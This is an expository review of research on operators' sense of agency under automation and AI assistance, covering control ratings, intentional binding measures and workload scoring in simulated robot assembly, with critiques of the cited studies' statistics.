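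The other account is that people infer control from success. People who control something usually get what they want from it, so someone who gets what she wants may conclude that she was in control, even though the result may have had another cause. Metcalfe and Greene found signs of this reasoning in 2007 with a computer game in which players moved a box to catch Xs. Players' ratings of control depended heavily on how well they did, even when the game helped them by counting near misses as catches.

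Many researchers now think that both processes contribute. In Moore and Fletcher's cue integration theory, people weight each source of evidence by its reliability. They should rely mostly on the comparison when feedback is immediate and predictable, and more on the outcome when feedback is slow or unclear. To test the two accounts against each other, an experimenter needs a machine that improves a person's results by ignoring some of their commands.

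### Assistance that ignores mistakes

Wen, Yamashita and Asama (2015), in *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action*, had 17 students steer a moving dot into a square in one corner of a screen as quickly as possible. Each press of the left or right key turned the dot by 10 degrees, after a delay of 100, 400 or 700 milliseconds that stayed the same within a trial. In half of the 60 trials, the computer carried out every command. In the other half, whenever the dot was heading within 90 degrees of the square, the computer ignored any key press that would have turned it away. The researchers told the students only that the dot might sometimes respond late or be out of their control. After each trial, the students rated their control over the dot from 1 to 9.

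Longer delays lowered the ratings, as the comparator model predicts. With a delay of 100 milliseconds, assistance changed neither the ratings nor the time students needed. At 400 and 700 milliseconds, assisted students reached the square faster and with fewer key presses. They rated their control higher even though the computer ignored 43.5% of their key presses at 400 milliseconds and 50.4% at 700, compared with 31.5% at 100. Only one student noticed that the dot often failed to respond when it was heading for the square.

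So success can outweigh a large loss of actual control, at least when feedback is slow, but it doesn't cancel the effect of delay. Students performed at least as well with assistance and a 400-millisecond delay as they did with no assistance and a 100-millisecond delay, but they rated their control lower. Their ratings also correlated more strongly with delay than with assistance (the average within-student correlations were −0.38 and 0.14).

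Wen and colleagues also estimated how assistance raised the ratings, using a path analysis (a set of linked regressions). The direct path was 0.00 and the path through better performance was 0.13, which is limited evidence that performance explained the whole effect. Performance and ratings were both outcomes of the experiment, so the analysis cannot prove that one caused the other. The first version of the model also fitted the data badly. The simplified version fitted perfectly, but it contained every path from the experimental conditions to performance and ratings, so it would fit any data from this design.

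Oishi, Tanaka and Watanabe (2018), in *Feedback of action outcome retrospectively influences sense of agency*, tested more cleanly whether people infer control from success, by making success a matter of luck. Their 22 volunteers steered a similar dot to a target that switched between white and blue at random intervals, and the computer ignored none of their key presses. They saw the message "Success" if they arrived while the target was white and "Fail" if they arrived while it was blue. They evidently couldn't time their arrival, because each had on average about 50 successes and 48 failures. The researchers excluded the other trials, which ended in collisions with obstacles. Successful and failed trials took the same time and the same number of key presses. Seeing "Success" rather than "Fail" still led participants to rate their control of the dot higher, even though the message appeared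 after the steering was over. The gap was wider on courses with four obstacles than on courses with one.

### How much assistance it takes

Assistance in the experiment of Wen and colleagues was either on or off. Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021), in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, varied it by degrees in two experiments with 30 people each. Participants used a joystick to keep a thin cursor on the centre of a wide bar, which moved unpredictably and changed its width. The computer displayed the cursor nearer to the centre than the joystick had put it, or further away:

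displayed error = (1 − a) × the participant's own error

Here a is the level of assistance, and a negative level means obstruction. If the joystick puts the cursor 100 pixels from the centre, the participant sees an error of 10 pixels with 90% assistance and 166 pixels with −66%. At 100%, the cursor follows the centre perfectly whatever she does.

Each trial had 11.6 seconds of visible tracking. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how much they had controlled the cursor and how well they had performed. The researchers did not tell them about the assistance. The table compares the ratings at each level of assistance with those under full manual control. The effect size, d, is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of that difference across participants, and 0.5 is a medium-sized effect.

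| Assistance | Displayed error if own error is 100 pixels | Control rating, compared with manual | Performance rating, compared with manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| −66% | 166 | Lower (d = 0.75) | Lower |
| −33% | 133 | No significant difference | Lower |
| 33% | 67 | Higher (d = 0.65) | Higher |
| 66% | 34 | No significant difference | Higher |
| 80%, 85%, 90% | 20, 15, 10 | No significant difference | Higher |
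| 95% | 5 | Lower (d = 0.54) | Higher |
| 100% | 0 | Lower in both experiments (d = 0.58 and 0.64) | Higher |

The levels from 80% to 95% come from the second experiment. Participants also rated their control significantly higher at 80%, 85% and 90% than at 95% and 100%. (One sentence in the article reverses this result, but its table of tests is clear.) Performance ratings kept rising and were higher at 100% than at 95%.

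In the experiment by Ueda and colleagues, only 33% automation produced agency ratings significantly above those for manual control, so their conclusion that automation boosted the sense of agency up to the 90% level is generous. From 66% to 90%, ratings didn't differ significantly from manual ones, though with 30 participants this doesn't prove they were equal. It is still troubling that participants did not report a clear loss of control at 90%, when the joystick had a tenth of its normal influence on the error.

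Success alone does not easily explain the drop in rated control at 95% and 100% assistance, because people thought they were performing better than ever. Ueda and colleagues suggest that participants could roughly predict where their own movements would put the cursor, and stopped crediting themselves when the displayed result was much better than they had predicted. One participant's recordings show that the hidden cursor, which the joystick actually controlled, strayed further from the target as assistance increased. This participant may have steered less carefully because the display looked fine, or may have had no visible error left to correct.

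The 90% threshold probably doesn't carry over to other machines. Ueda and colleagues expect it to be higher for a machine like a tanker, which responds so slowly that the captain can hardly predict the result of a command. The threshold also depended on continuous steering, because the cursor vanished if a participant stopped moving it for more than a second. In Berberian and colleagues' flight simulator, where automation took over whole steps of the task, ratings of control fell as the level of automation rose.

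### A key that does nothing

In a 2017 experiment by Inoue, Takeda and Kimura, which Oishi and colleagues describe, participants felt more control when a computer assisted them, even though a message before each trial told them whether it would.

In *Explicit Sense of Agency in an Automatic Control Situation*, Nakashima and Kumada (2020) also told participants about the automation, but not when it was active. They asked 27 people to brake a moving circle by pressing a key, and told them that the circle would sometimes stop independently of the key press, which it did in 75% of the trials. When the circle stopped abruptly and there was no visible goal, people rated their control clearly higher in manual trials than in automatic ones. A visible goal and a gradual stop each raised the ratings in automatic trials and lowered them in manual ones. With both together, the difference between manual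 and automatic trials was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.067). Most real brakes, valves and conveyors respond gradually and are used to reach a goal.

In *Task-irrelevant object response to action enhances the sense of agency* (Nakashima and Kumada, 2022), the same two researchers then added a flash that had nothing to do with stopping the circle. The circle stopped automatically near the goal in 90 of 105 trials per block, and in half of those 90 it flashed white when the participant pressed the key. The 24 participants again knew that the key often didn't stop the circle, and they rated from 0 to 10 to what extent they had stopped it themselves.

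Ratings averaged 6.08 with the flash and 5.82 without it. When the circle flashed at random moments instead, ratings fell from 5.91 to 5.54, so the flash didn't work merely by attracting attention. In a second experiment with 24 new people, the flash raised ratings from 5.07 to 5.51, while a square that appeared above the circle at each key press had no significant effect, so the response had to come from the controlled object itself. For a third group of 24, who knew their brake always worked, the flash made no difference.

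The researchers' explanation is that people who know about the automation ask themselves whether the system did it, and a circle that visibly reacts to the key makes them less sure that the system did it. They also report that the flash helped most the people who felt the greatest loss of control under automation, with a correlation of 0.43. That finding is doubtful because they calculated both the loss and the gain by subtracting the same rating, the one from automatic trials without a flash. Any random error in that rating pushes loss and gain in the same direction, which produces a positive correlation even if the two are unrelated.

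The flash changed ratings by only a quarter to half a point. In the first experiment, a key with no effect on the stop scored 5.8 even without a flash, only one point out of ten below a working brake, which scored 6.8. In the third experiment, a working brake with a half-second delay scored 4.1, lower than the key that did nothing in the first. That comparison is rough because the two experiments used different people and different instructions.

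### Ratings in a workplace

An operator who rates her control at the end of a shift may be judging how much influence she had, but also how promptly the system responded, whether the screen acknowledged her commands and how well the shift went. This matters most when an employer compares ratings from before and after installing an AI system. Suppose an AI controller reduces spoiled batches but also limits the settings that operators enter, without telling them. The operators have lost some control, but their ratings could stay the same or even rise because production is going better.

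An employer can guard against this by comparing shifts with similar results, or by asking about one intervention before anybody knows how it turned out. The system's log should also show what share of the operator's commands took effect. Anyone checking that share in the experiment by Wen and colleagues would have seen at once what 16 of the 17 students missed. Ratings are more trustworthy when a machine responds immediately and visibly than when the process takes minutes to settle.

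Designers could also misuse these findings. A light that confirms a command has gone through is useful, but one that only confirms the button press may make an operator feel in control of something she isn't controlling. Nakashima and Kumada warn that this feeling could make people careless, and that a designer who creates it deliberately may be deceiving them.

None of the participants in these experiments were operators at work. They were mostly students or other adults in their late teens or twenties, they had practised for a few minutes, and nothing depended on the result. An experienced operator who knows how her machine normally responds might notice ignored commands much sooner. The assistance followed a fixed script and always helped, except in the obstructive trials, whereas a real AI system is sometimes wrong in ways that attract attention. Participants also had to act in every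 trial. Nakashima and Kumada say their flash would not help someone who only watches a system, which is much of an overseer's job. The experiments are therefore better evidence of the kinds of mistakes people make than of how large those mistakes would be on a factory floor.

### Instructing a computer and sharing a task with one

People increasingly tell an AI system what they want and leave it to act. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) reports an experiment that modelled this with a small online game and obtained usable data from 47 people. In one condition, the participant pressed an arrow key, the computer said the matching direction, "left" or "right", and a ghost moved that way to win or lose points. In the other, the participant pressed the space bar and the computer chose the direction at random. From time to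 time, participants rated how much they had caused the movement, from 0 to 4.

Participants mostly said they had caused the ghost's movement when they had chosen the direction, and mostly denied it when the computer had chosen. However, their estimates of time intervals showed no sense of agency over the movement. Winning points by chance did not lead them to claim control, which appears to contradict Oishi and colleagues. The likely reason is that participants in this game knew who had picked the direction, so they had little to infer from the result. Operators who give an AI system specific instructions may rate their control more accurately than those who press a general "optimise" button, but only if they can see whether the system followed the instruction.

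People can also report less control because someone else might act. Le, Burke and Bayliss (2026), in *Working with an Online Artificial Partner*, asked 142 people to stop a growing circle before it turned red and they lost the most points. Sometimes they worked alone and sometimes with "Bobby", a scripted program that appeared as a smiling face and could also stop the circle. They rated their control on a slider from 1 to 100, and gave lower ratings when they worked with Bobby. A second experiment, which had 102 participants according to PsyPost's *The bystander effect applies to virtual agents, new psychology research shows*, added a condition in which Bobby was present but unable to act. Le and colleagues conclude that Bobby's ability to intervene, not its mere presence, lowered the ratings. The lower ratings may be accurate, since a partner who may act first does take away some control.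 Likewise, an operator who gives a low rating after an AI system gains the power to stop a machine may be correctly reporting a loss of control.

### Ratings with language models

Bobby and the talking computer were simple scripts. Most of the rating experiments with real language models are about writing. In these, unlike in the dot and joystick tasks, the researchers don't set how much influence the writer has over the final text, so a lower rating may be accurate or mistaken.

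Control ratings often fall as the AI does more. *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms* (2025) cites work by Draxler and colleagues in which people perceived less control as AI support increased. The form of the support also matters. In *Understanding and Supporting Formal Email Exchange by Answering AI-Generated Questions* (2025), people replied to emails without AI, by writing prompts for an AI, or by answering AI-generated questions. They rated both their agency and their control lowest when they answered questions. The effect was very consistent across participants, though the published test statistics imply that there were only 12. One possible reason for the lower ratings is that whoever asks the questions decides what the reply will be about. Earlier results reviewed in *No Evidence for LLMs Being Useful in Problem Reframing* (2025) fit this explanation. Some people felt less agency when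 they built on an AI's ideas, while others kept a strong sense of agency when the system guided them to refine its output step by step.

Writers also disagree about what makes them feel in control. Some participants in *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* (2025) attributed it to their instructions to the AI, others to being able to keep to their usual way of writing. One felt "obviously still in control" because they had deleted a few sentences. In *From Use to Oversight* (2026), people's reasons for feeling in control included being able to write their own text and not being nudged. An operator who accepts an AI system's production schedule but moves two jobs might likewise feel in control because of those two changes.

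*Who Thinks First?* (2026) uses a single item for control, "I felt in control during the writing process". An item like this leaves each person to decide which part of the work counts. The study separately measures whether people would put their name to the text. Separating the two is sensible because in *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* people consistently rated their authorship lower than their control, although those who felt more of one tended to feel more of the other.

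Fewer of these experiments involve decisions like an operator's. *Aligning Minds and Machines* put people in a simulated autonomous car and varied the level of automation, the explanations, the user's engagement and how much the decisions conflicted. According to its full title, hierarchical explanations strengthened the sense of agency. For overseers, a stronger sense of agency would be an improvement only if the explanations also gave them more influence or helped them use the influence they had.

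### Agency over the decision

An operator who types in a setting calculated by an AI system changes the valve herself, but she did not choose the setting. Standard ratings measure her perceived control over the valve. Kong (2026), in *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency*, proposes measuring three levels separately: agency over the decision, over the action and over the outcome. Agency over the decision is the experience of originating a choice or intention and committing to it. The table gives Kong's sample statements, and the right-hand column applies them to this operator.

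| Level | Sample statement | The operator's likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | "I chose this option." | No, or only in the sense that she didn't object |
| Action | "I controlled how my hand moved." | Yes |
| Outcome | "I made the light turn on." | Yes, for the change in the valve |

Kong argues that deciding is a mental action that can happen without any movement, as when people select an intention, revise it, or deliberately hold back. As evidence that mental actions can produce a sense of agency, Kong cites an experiment in which people believed that either their movement or their thought had triggered a sound. They reported about as much agency for the thought as for the movement. This supports the idea that agency ratings need not be about movement, and it also shows that people can give high ratings merely because they believe they caused an outcome.

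The distinction is particularly useful for oversight because overseers most often decide to leave the AI alone. There is then no action to rate, and the outcome is the same as it would have been without the overseer. Researchers have to ask about the decision to tell an overseer who checked the AI's setting and accepted it from one who never considered an alternative.

Kong predicts that suggestions from an AI will lower people's sense of having made the decision and leave their sense of causing the outcome unchanged. Researchers would test this by comparing choices that people made by themselves with choices that they adopted after an AI had strongly suggested them. The paper is conceptual and reports no data. The ratings would also probably miss the cases that matter most. Kong is worried about AI systems that shape which options come to mind and how the trade-offs look, often with little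 reflection by the user. People who don't notice this influence will presumably still say "I chose this option", just as Wen's students kept claiming control over a dot that did not respond to their input.

A rating of decision-level agency therefore needs a behavioural measure beside it. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), in which people made 50 predictions with AI advice, comes close to pairing the two. It asks participants whether they felt that the AI guided their opinion, and records when they changed a prediction to match correct advice. A plant could do something similar by having operators write down their own setting on a few occasions before they see the AI's. If an operator regularly replaces her own setting with the AI's and still reports that the choice was entirely hers, her rating is a poor guide to who is deciding.

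## Time-perception measures of the sense of agency

An operator who rates her control may give the answer she thinks her employer wants, or infer it from how well the shift went. Researchers have therefore looked for a measure that doesn't require people to rate their control, and the most popular one uses time perception. When people press a key and hear a tone a moment later, they tend to judge the gap as shorter than an equally long gap between two events they had no part in. Patrick Haggard and colleagues described this effect in 2002 and called it intentional binding. Many researchers now treat it as an indirect measure of the sense of agency, assuming that a stronger sense of agency makes the gap seem shorter.

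Direct questions have other drawbacks. *Time perception and the experience of agency in meditation and hypnosis* points out that reflecting on one's agency might change the experience the researcher wants to measure. Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian (2023), in *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control and acceptability*, worried that the question would affect later answers, since someone who has just said she felt in control might call the system more acceptable. A question about milliseconds largely avoids these problems, because few people would know which answer makes them look good.

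### The clock method and interval estimation

In the clock method, a participant watches a hand move around an on-screen clock face, originally once every 2.56 seconds, and presses a key whenever she likes. A tone follows, typically after 250 milliseconds. She then reports where the hand was when she pressed the key or, in other trials, when she heard the tone. The researcher also needs baseline trials with only a key press or only a tone, because people misjudge the timing of single events too.

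*Priming determinist beliefs diminishes implicit (but not explicit) components of self-agency* gives typical figures. People judged the time of their key press almost exactly right when no tone followed, but 26 milliseconds late when one did. They judged a tone that came by itself to be 58 milliseconds late, and a tone they had caused to be 4 milliseconds early. The perceived time of the key press therefore shifted 26 milliseconds towards the tone, and that of the tone shifted 63 milliseconds towards the key press. The total binding was 89 milliseconds, or about two marks on a clock face with 60 marks.

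In interval estimation, the participant judges the interval between an action and its outcome in milliseconds, or reproduces it by holding down a key. The method is simpler and easier to combine with a realistic task because the participant doesn't have to watch a clock.

Suppose that a valve responds 1,500 milliseconds after a command. An operator judges the delay as 1,300 milliseconds when she gave the command herself and as 1,650 milliseconds when the automation gave it. Her estimation errors are:

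- own command: 1,300 − 1,500 = −200 ms
- automatic command: 1,650 − 1,500 = +150 ms

The binding effect is the difference between the two errors, −200 − 150 = −350 milliseconds. Some researchers treat a single error, such as −200, as a binding score. Kong, Vernet and Farnè (2026), in *The sense of agency in near and far space*, call this a misinterpretation because people misjudge intervals for many reasons. In *Sense of agency predicts severity of moral judgments*, people underestimated the delay by 205 milliseconds after their own action and by 164 milliseconds in control trials, so only 41 milliseconds, a fifth of the error, was related to acting.

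Leaving out this subtraction can lead to wrong conclusions about remote control. Two earlier studies suggested that people feel less agency over distant outcomes, which would matter to an operator in a control room far from the valves. In both, people judged a 200-millisecond delay as shorter when the outcome appeared nearby, but neither study tested whether the difference between acting and the baseline was larger for near outcomes than for far ones. Kong and colleagues tested this and found that binding was 6 milliseconds stronger for near outcomes in one study (standard error 8) and 7 milliseconds stronger in the other (standard error 6), so the evidence was inconclusive. Their own data suggest that short gaps seem shorter nearby whether or not the person acts.

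### Automation in a flight simulator

The best-known use of binding to study automation is the flight simulator experiment by Berberian and colleagues. It tested 13 people from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA who had no particular expertise in flying aircraft. After the participant or the automation had steered the aircraft away from another one, a message reported whether the manoeuvre had resolved the conflict. The message appeared 750, 1,500 or 2,250 milliseconds after the command, although the researchers told participants that the delay could be anything from 1 to 2,999 milliseconds. Participants estimated this delay on a scale from 0 to 3 seconds.

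Participants worked at all four levels of automation in random order. They completed nine trials at each level (three for each delay), then gave a single agency rating. With each step up in automation, their delay estimates became longer and their agency ratings fell. Both effects were large, with a partial eta squared (the share of variation a factor accounts for once the other factors are set aside) of 0.69 for the estimates and 0.79 for the ratings.

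Automation had no significant effect on the estimates when the delay was 750 milliseconds. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) found almost the reverse in *Common intentional binding effects across diverse sensory modalities in touch-free voluntary actions*. They tested delays of 250, 550 and 850 milliseconds and observed binding only at 250. Berberian and colleagues suggest that binding occurs within a time window that depends on the task. If they are right, a null result is hard to interpret. Two control systems might produce the same estimates because operators feel equally in control of both, or because the researcher chose the wrong delay.

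Under full automatic control, participants had no button to press, so they timed the delay from a green light and a short sound. Comparisons with that level therefore can't separate the effect of losing control from the effect of not making a movement. The more interesting result is that estimates also rose with automation across the other three levels, where participants always timed the delay from the same button press. But these levels also differed in how much participants had been doing just before the delay. *Intentional Binding* (Gutzeit, Weller and colleagues, 2023) describes a common model of time perception in which the brain counts the pulses of an internal pacemaker and misses some when attention is elsewhere. Someone who has just chosen a heading and dialled it in may still be preoccupied when the delay begins, and so judge it as shorter. Differences in workload, rather than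 in the sense of agency, could then explain part of the pattern.

Berberian and colleagues also calculated the correlation between each participant's estimates and ratings. It averaged −0.84, and they concluded that binding closely tracked explicit judgements of agency. This is weaker evidence than the size of the correlation suggests, because each participant's correlation rests on only four points, one for each level of automation. With so few points, two unrelated measures would give a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, about 16% of the time. All 13 participants showed much the same pattern, which is too consistent to be due to chance but could be due to the experiment's design.

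A participant might rate her control at 3, 2, 1 and 0 across the four levels of automation and give average estimates of 1.3, 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6 seconds. Her ratings and estimates would have a correlation of −1. But the number of steps she carried out herself would also be 3, 2, 1 and 0, so it would correlate just as strongly with her estimates, even though it doesn't measure a feeling. Any two measures that change steadily with the level of automation will correlate with each other. To show that binding tracks the feeling of control, researchers would have to hold the level of automation constant and check whether higher ratings still go with shorter estimates. This experiment cannot test that because participants gave only one rating per level.

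### System accuracy and displayed confidence

Vantrepotte and colleagues studied an assistant that could be wrong and could display how confident it was. They used binding as their only measure of agency. They recruited 40 people and analysed data from 34, excluding six whose estimates barely followed the actual delays.

On each trial, participants saw a cloud of moving dots for 0.8 seconds and had to avoid it by pressing the left or right arrow key. In half of the 432 trials they chose the direction themselves, and in the other half they had to follow the system's choice. Depending on the block, the system was less accurate than the participants, about as accurate, or more accurate. In half of the trials it also displayed its confidence on a scale up to 100. A sound followed the key press, and participants judged the delay as 250, 750 or 1,250 milliseconds. They did this before learning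 whether the choice had been correct, so success could not affect the estimate in the way it affects ratings.

The table shows the main results for the estimates. A more negative error means a shorter perceived delay, which Vantrepotte and colleagues interpret as a stronger sense of agency.

| Comparison | Average error (ms) | Partial eta squared |
|---|---|---|
| System accuracy low, medium, high | −159, −146, −127 | 0.215 |
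| Own choice, system's choice | −137, −151 | 0.109 (p = 0.053) |
| Low accuracy, high accuracy, when the system displayed its confidence | −184, −121 | 0.097 (interaction) |
| Own choice, system's choice, when it didn't | −121, −156 | 0.307 (interaction) |

People showed the most binding with the least accurate system, as Vantrepotte and colleagues had predicted. They reasoned that people put more effort into a task when their assistant is poor, and that this effort strengthens the sense of agency. If so, a binding score partly measures effort. Participants found the most accurate system the most useful (67 out of 100, compared with 45 for the least accurate). An employer who picked the system with the highest binding score would therefore get the one that made the most mistakes and that participants found least useful.

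The comparison between own and imposed choices is even harder to accept as a measure of agency. When the system didn't display its confidence, people showed more binding for choices it imposed on them than for their own. In Berberian's simulator, binding weakened as automation increased. Binding cannot be a straightforward measure of control in both studies unless having to obey a machine increases the sense of agency.

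Vantrepotte and colleagues say in their abstract that the sense of agency increased with the more explicable system, which displayed its confidence. In their results section, they report only the interactions and no overall effect of the display on binding. The published averages imply errors of about −150 milliseconds with the confidence display and −138 without it. The display made binding depend on system accuracy. It also helped people choose correctly when they were free to choose (82% of the time, compared with 79% without it), but this benefit was significant only with the most accurate system.

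Vantrepotte and colleagues cite earlier studies with more favourable results for explanation. In their own earlier experiment, displaying the system's confidence raised both binding and explicit reports of agency, and people found the system more acceptable. Le Goff and colleagues (2018) had a system announce what it was about to do, and reported improvements in agency, performance and acceptability. Displaying a system's confidence may well help operators, but the 2023 experiment is not good evidence that it makes them feel more in control.

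### Binding, loudness and ratings

If binding and ratings both measure the sense of agency, people who score high on one should tend to score high on the other. Dewey and Knoblich (2014), in *Do Implicit and Explicit Measures of the Sense of Agency Measure the Same Thing?*, tested this with 78 people in Budapest. They also measured sensory attenuation, people's tendency to perceive the effects of their own actions as weaker than effects they did not cause. The usual explanation is that the brain predicts the sensation and reduces its intensity.

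In the attenuation task, participants heard two tones and said which was louder. The participant's key press triggered the first tone in some blocks, and the computer triggered it in others. The program adjusted the second tone until the two sounded equally loud. In the binding task, participants reproduced delays of 200, 400 and 1,200 milliseconds by holding down the space bar. These delays either followed the participant's own key press or separated two tones that the computer played. Participants also rated from 1 to 9 how confident they were that their key presses had produced the tones.

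Binding was strong on average. Attenuation appeared only in the people who did the binding task first. The correlations among people were:

| Measures compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Binding at one delay and binding at another | 0.41 to 0.72 |
| Binding and ratings from the same task | 0.08 to 0.17 |
| Attenuation and ratings from the same task | 0.17 |
| Binding and attenuation | 0.13 to 0.25 |

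Only the correlations in the first row were statistically significant. Binding scores were fairly stable from one delay to another, so noise alone does not explain why they did not agree with the ratings. With 78 people, though, a correlation of 0.17 is compatible with true values from about −0.05 to 0.38, so the study may have missed a weak relationship. Dewey and Knoblich also note that participants had little reason to doubt that they had caused the tones, so their ratings had less room to reflect the processes behind binding. The measures might agree better in a factory, where it is often unclear whether the operator or the AI system caused a change.

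These results are compatible with the correlation of −0.84 from the flight simulator, because automation can change both measures within a person even if the people with the highest ratings don't show the most binding. But an employer who wanted to use binding to identify the operators who feel least in control would need the measures to correlate across people, and Dewey and Knoblich didn't find that they did.

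### Intention or causality

Several recent experiments cast doubt on whether binding requires a voluntary action. Kong, Aberkane and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence in favor of the existence of “intentional” binding*, compared the effects of the participant's own movement, a movement imposed on the participant, and an external signal, each followed by a sound or light. In the virtual-reality version, the experimenter imposed the movement by pushing the participant's finger onto the button. All three events were about equally predictable. People judged the delay before the sound or light as shorter after both kinds of movement than after the external signal, but no shorter after their own movement than after the imposed one. The researchers attribute binding to the way the brain combines sensory signals and predicts their timing.

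Gutzeit and colleagues tested binding when people acted voluntarily but did not feel responsible for the result. They first reproduced the usual effect with 40 people, who either pressed a key to change the colour of a picture or watched it change. In a second experiment, participants pressed the key in both conditions and then saw a colour change, but in one condition the pictures had already been changing colour at random, so the last change seemed certain to happen anyway. Participants felt responsible for the change only when the pictures had not already been changing, yet binding was the same in both conditions. Binding therefore failed to detect a difference in felt responsibility in a situation close to that of an operator beside a process that an AI system keeps adjusting.

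Causality is one alternative explanation for binding. In the experiments in *Decoding time from space* (Han, Steinborn and Cao, 2026), people pressed a key at the moment they expected a flash. They expected it sooner when a key press had started the countdown than when a visual signal had, but they also expected it sooner when a machine had pressed a lever. If a machine's action produces binding in the person who watches it, binding is a poor measure of whether that person feels responsible for what the machine did. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* also favours causal inference and notes that the effects of intention that researchers did find were rather small.

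Attention is another possible explanation, particularly for the clock method, because a key press before a tone changes where people look. The two methods may not measure the same thing. Siebertz and Jansen, whose comparison Han and colleagues summarise, tested people with both and found moderate evidence that the two binding scores were uncorrelated. They also found that the clock scores were more consistent.

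Defenders of binding reply that it measures the immediate feeling of agency while ratings measure the judgement of agency, so the two need not agree. Moore, Middleton and colleagues (2012), in *Exploring implicit and explicit aspects of sense of agency*, looked for evidence of this with a key that produced a tone in a random half of 300 trials. After each trial, the 20 participants used a clock to report when they had pressed the key and predicted how likely a tone was on the next trial.

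Binding grew stronger after a run of tones, as if people had learned to associate the key with the tone. People tended to predict a tone less after such a run, because they felt it was due to end, although the expected linear trend was not significant (p = 0.64). Moore and colleagues concluded that implicit and explicit agency are separable but probably not fully independent. However, they asked people to predict a tone, not to rate how much they had caused one, and a prediction does not show whether someone feels in control.

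Two other studies give the defenders some support. In *Priming determinist beliefs*, an attempt to weaken people's belief in free will lowered binding from 100 to 77 milliseconds and left explicit agency unchanged, but the result only just reached significance in a one-tailed test (p = 0.048). According to its title, *Mirror-gazing-induced dissociation impairs self-reported and implicit sense of agency* (2026) found that both self-reported and implicit measures fell.

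The two-part account can explain why binding and ratings diverge, but it less easily explains why binding and sensory attenuation, both supposedly implicit, were uncorrelated, or why the clock and interval methods disagree. It also removes much of binding's appeal, because if the immediate feeling is separate from the judgement, an employer cannot use a binding score to learn how much control operators believe they have. Kong and colleagues add that an implicit measure of agency is not the same as a measure of implicit agency. The word "implicit" describes how researchers take the measurement and does not specify what the result reflects.

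### Use on a shop floor

Binding experiments need many repetitions because individual time judgements are so erratic.

| Study | People analysed | Timing judgements per person |
|---|---|---|
| Berberian and colleagues | 13 | 36 |
| Dewey and Knoblich | 78 | 180 |
| Moore and colleagues | 20 | 350 |
| Vantrepotte and colleagues | 34 | 432 |

Participants in the experiment by Vantrepotte and colleagues attended two two-hour sessions, including training. Berberian and colleagues used far fewer trials, with only three for each combination of delay and automation. That is enough to estimate a group average but provides very little data on each person.

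A rough calculation shows how little. In one study that Han and colleagues cite, a single person's clock reports of a sound varied from trial to trial with a standard deviation of about 111 milliseconds. A binding score from the clock method combines four averages: key press and tone, each with and without the other. If all four kinds of report vary equally and the operator makes 30 of each, the standard error of her score is:

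111 × √(4/30) ≈ 41 ms

Her score after 120 trials is then uncertain by about 80 milliseconds either way, almost as much as the 89-millisecond effect in the earlier example. The difference between her scores on two shifts is uncertain by about 112 milliseconds. Scores also vary widely between people. *Dopamine and sense of agency* reports an average binding score of 85 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 136, among about 200 people, some of whom used drugs. If the scores were normally distributed, about a quarter of these people would have shown no binding or reversed binding. It would be absurd to conclude that they felt no control over their own key presses.

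The procedure also interferes with the work. An operator who stops after every command to estimate a delay isn't watching the machine, and one who follows a clock hand is hardly watching it at all. The method needs a distinct command followed shortly by a distinct effect. Dewey and Knoblich mention binding at delays of up to four seconds, but a column or furnace may take minutes to respond, and by then several other things may have affected it. An overseer who leaves the AI system alone gives no command to time. The researcher also has to set the delay, or at least keep it equal across conditions, which few plants would allow on a running process.

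Binding is therefore unsuitable for routine use on a shop floor or for assessing individual operators. It might be worth adding to a simulator study that compares two designs across a group, for example two ways of approving a robot's next movement. The action, the delay and the preceding work would have to be the same for both designs, and participants should also rate their control. If the time estimates differed but the ratings didn't, the company would still not know which design made people feel more in control, so it would have to base its decision on the ratings.

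## Autonomy, pace, posture and workload in simulated assembly

In simulated assembly, people build something with a robot arm in a laboratory, and researchers vary who sets the pace, chooses the order of the steps or does each task. Most of the arms are collaborative robots, or cobots, designed to work next to people without a safety cage. These tasks are closer to an operator's job than tasks with moving dots or timed tones, but many of the researchers measure workload or posture and never ask participants whether they felt in control.

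### The demand-control model

Robert Karasek proposed in 1979 that strain at work depends on how a job's demands combine with job control, which he called decision latitude. High and low levels of each give four kinds of job. The table applies these to a worker who assembles parts with a robot.

| | Low control | High control |
|---|---|---|
| High demands | High-strain job: the robot delivers parts quickly and dictates the order | Active job: the deadline is tight, but the worker starts each step and chooses the order |
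| Low demands | Passive job: the worker waits for a slow robot and then does what it requires | Low-strain job: the worker has plenty of time and a free choice |

Karasek predicted that high-strain jobs would cause the most strain and active jobs the most learning. A robot or scheduling system that sets the pace lowers the worker's control at any speed. If the pace is fast, the job becomes high-strain. If it is slow, the job becomes passive, which is dull but less exhausting. Under this model, slowing the robot down could help a worker who can't keep up, and so could letting the worker decide when to start and what to do next.

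Control might reduce strain by the same amount whatever the demands, or it might help most when demands are high, which researchers call buffering. A study needs all four combinations in the table to distinguish these possibilities. In 2010, Jan Häusser and colleagues reviewed a decade of research on the model and found much better support for separate effects of demands and control than for buffering.

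### Scoring workload with NASA-TLX

Most assembly experiments measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After a task, people rate six aspects of it from 0 to 100. The performance scale runs from perfect (0) to failure (100), so a higher rating always means a higher load. In the full version, people also choose which aspect in each of the 15 possible pairs contributed more to their workload. An aspect's weight is the number of times the person chose it.

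| Aspect | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Physical demand | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| Temporal demand (time pressure) | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Performance | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Effort | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Frustration | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 330 | 15 | 970 |

The weighted score is 970 / 15 ≈ 64.7. Many researchers skip the pairs and take the plain average, which is 330 / 6 = 55. The two versions differ by almost ten points for the same person and task, so a plant should check which version a study used before comparing its scores with published ones. Some researchers also change the scale. *Real-time human progress estimation with online dynamic time warping for collaborative robotics*, which tested an assembly robot that anticipates its partner's next step, used a five-point scale from "very low" to "very high".

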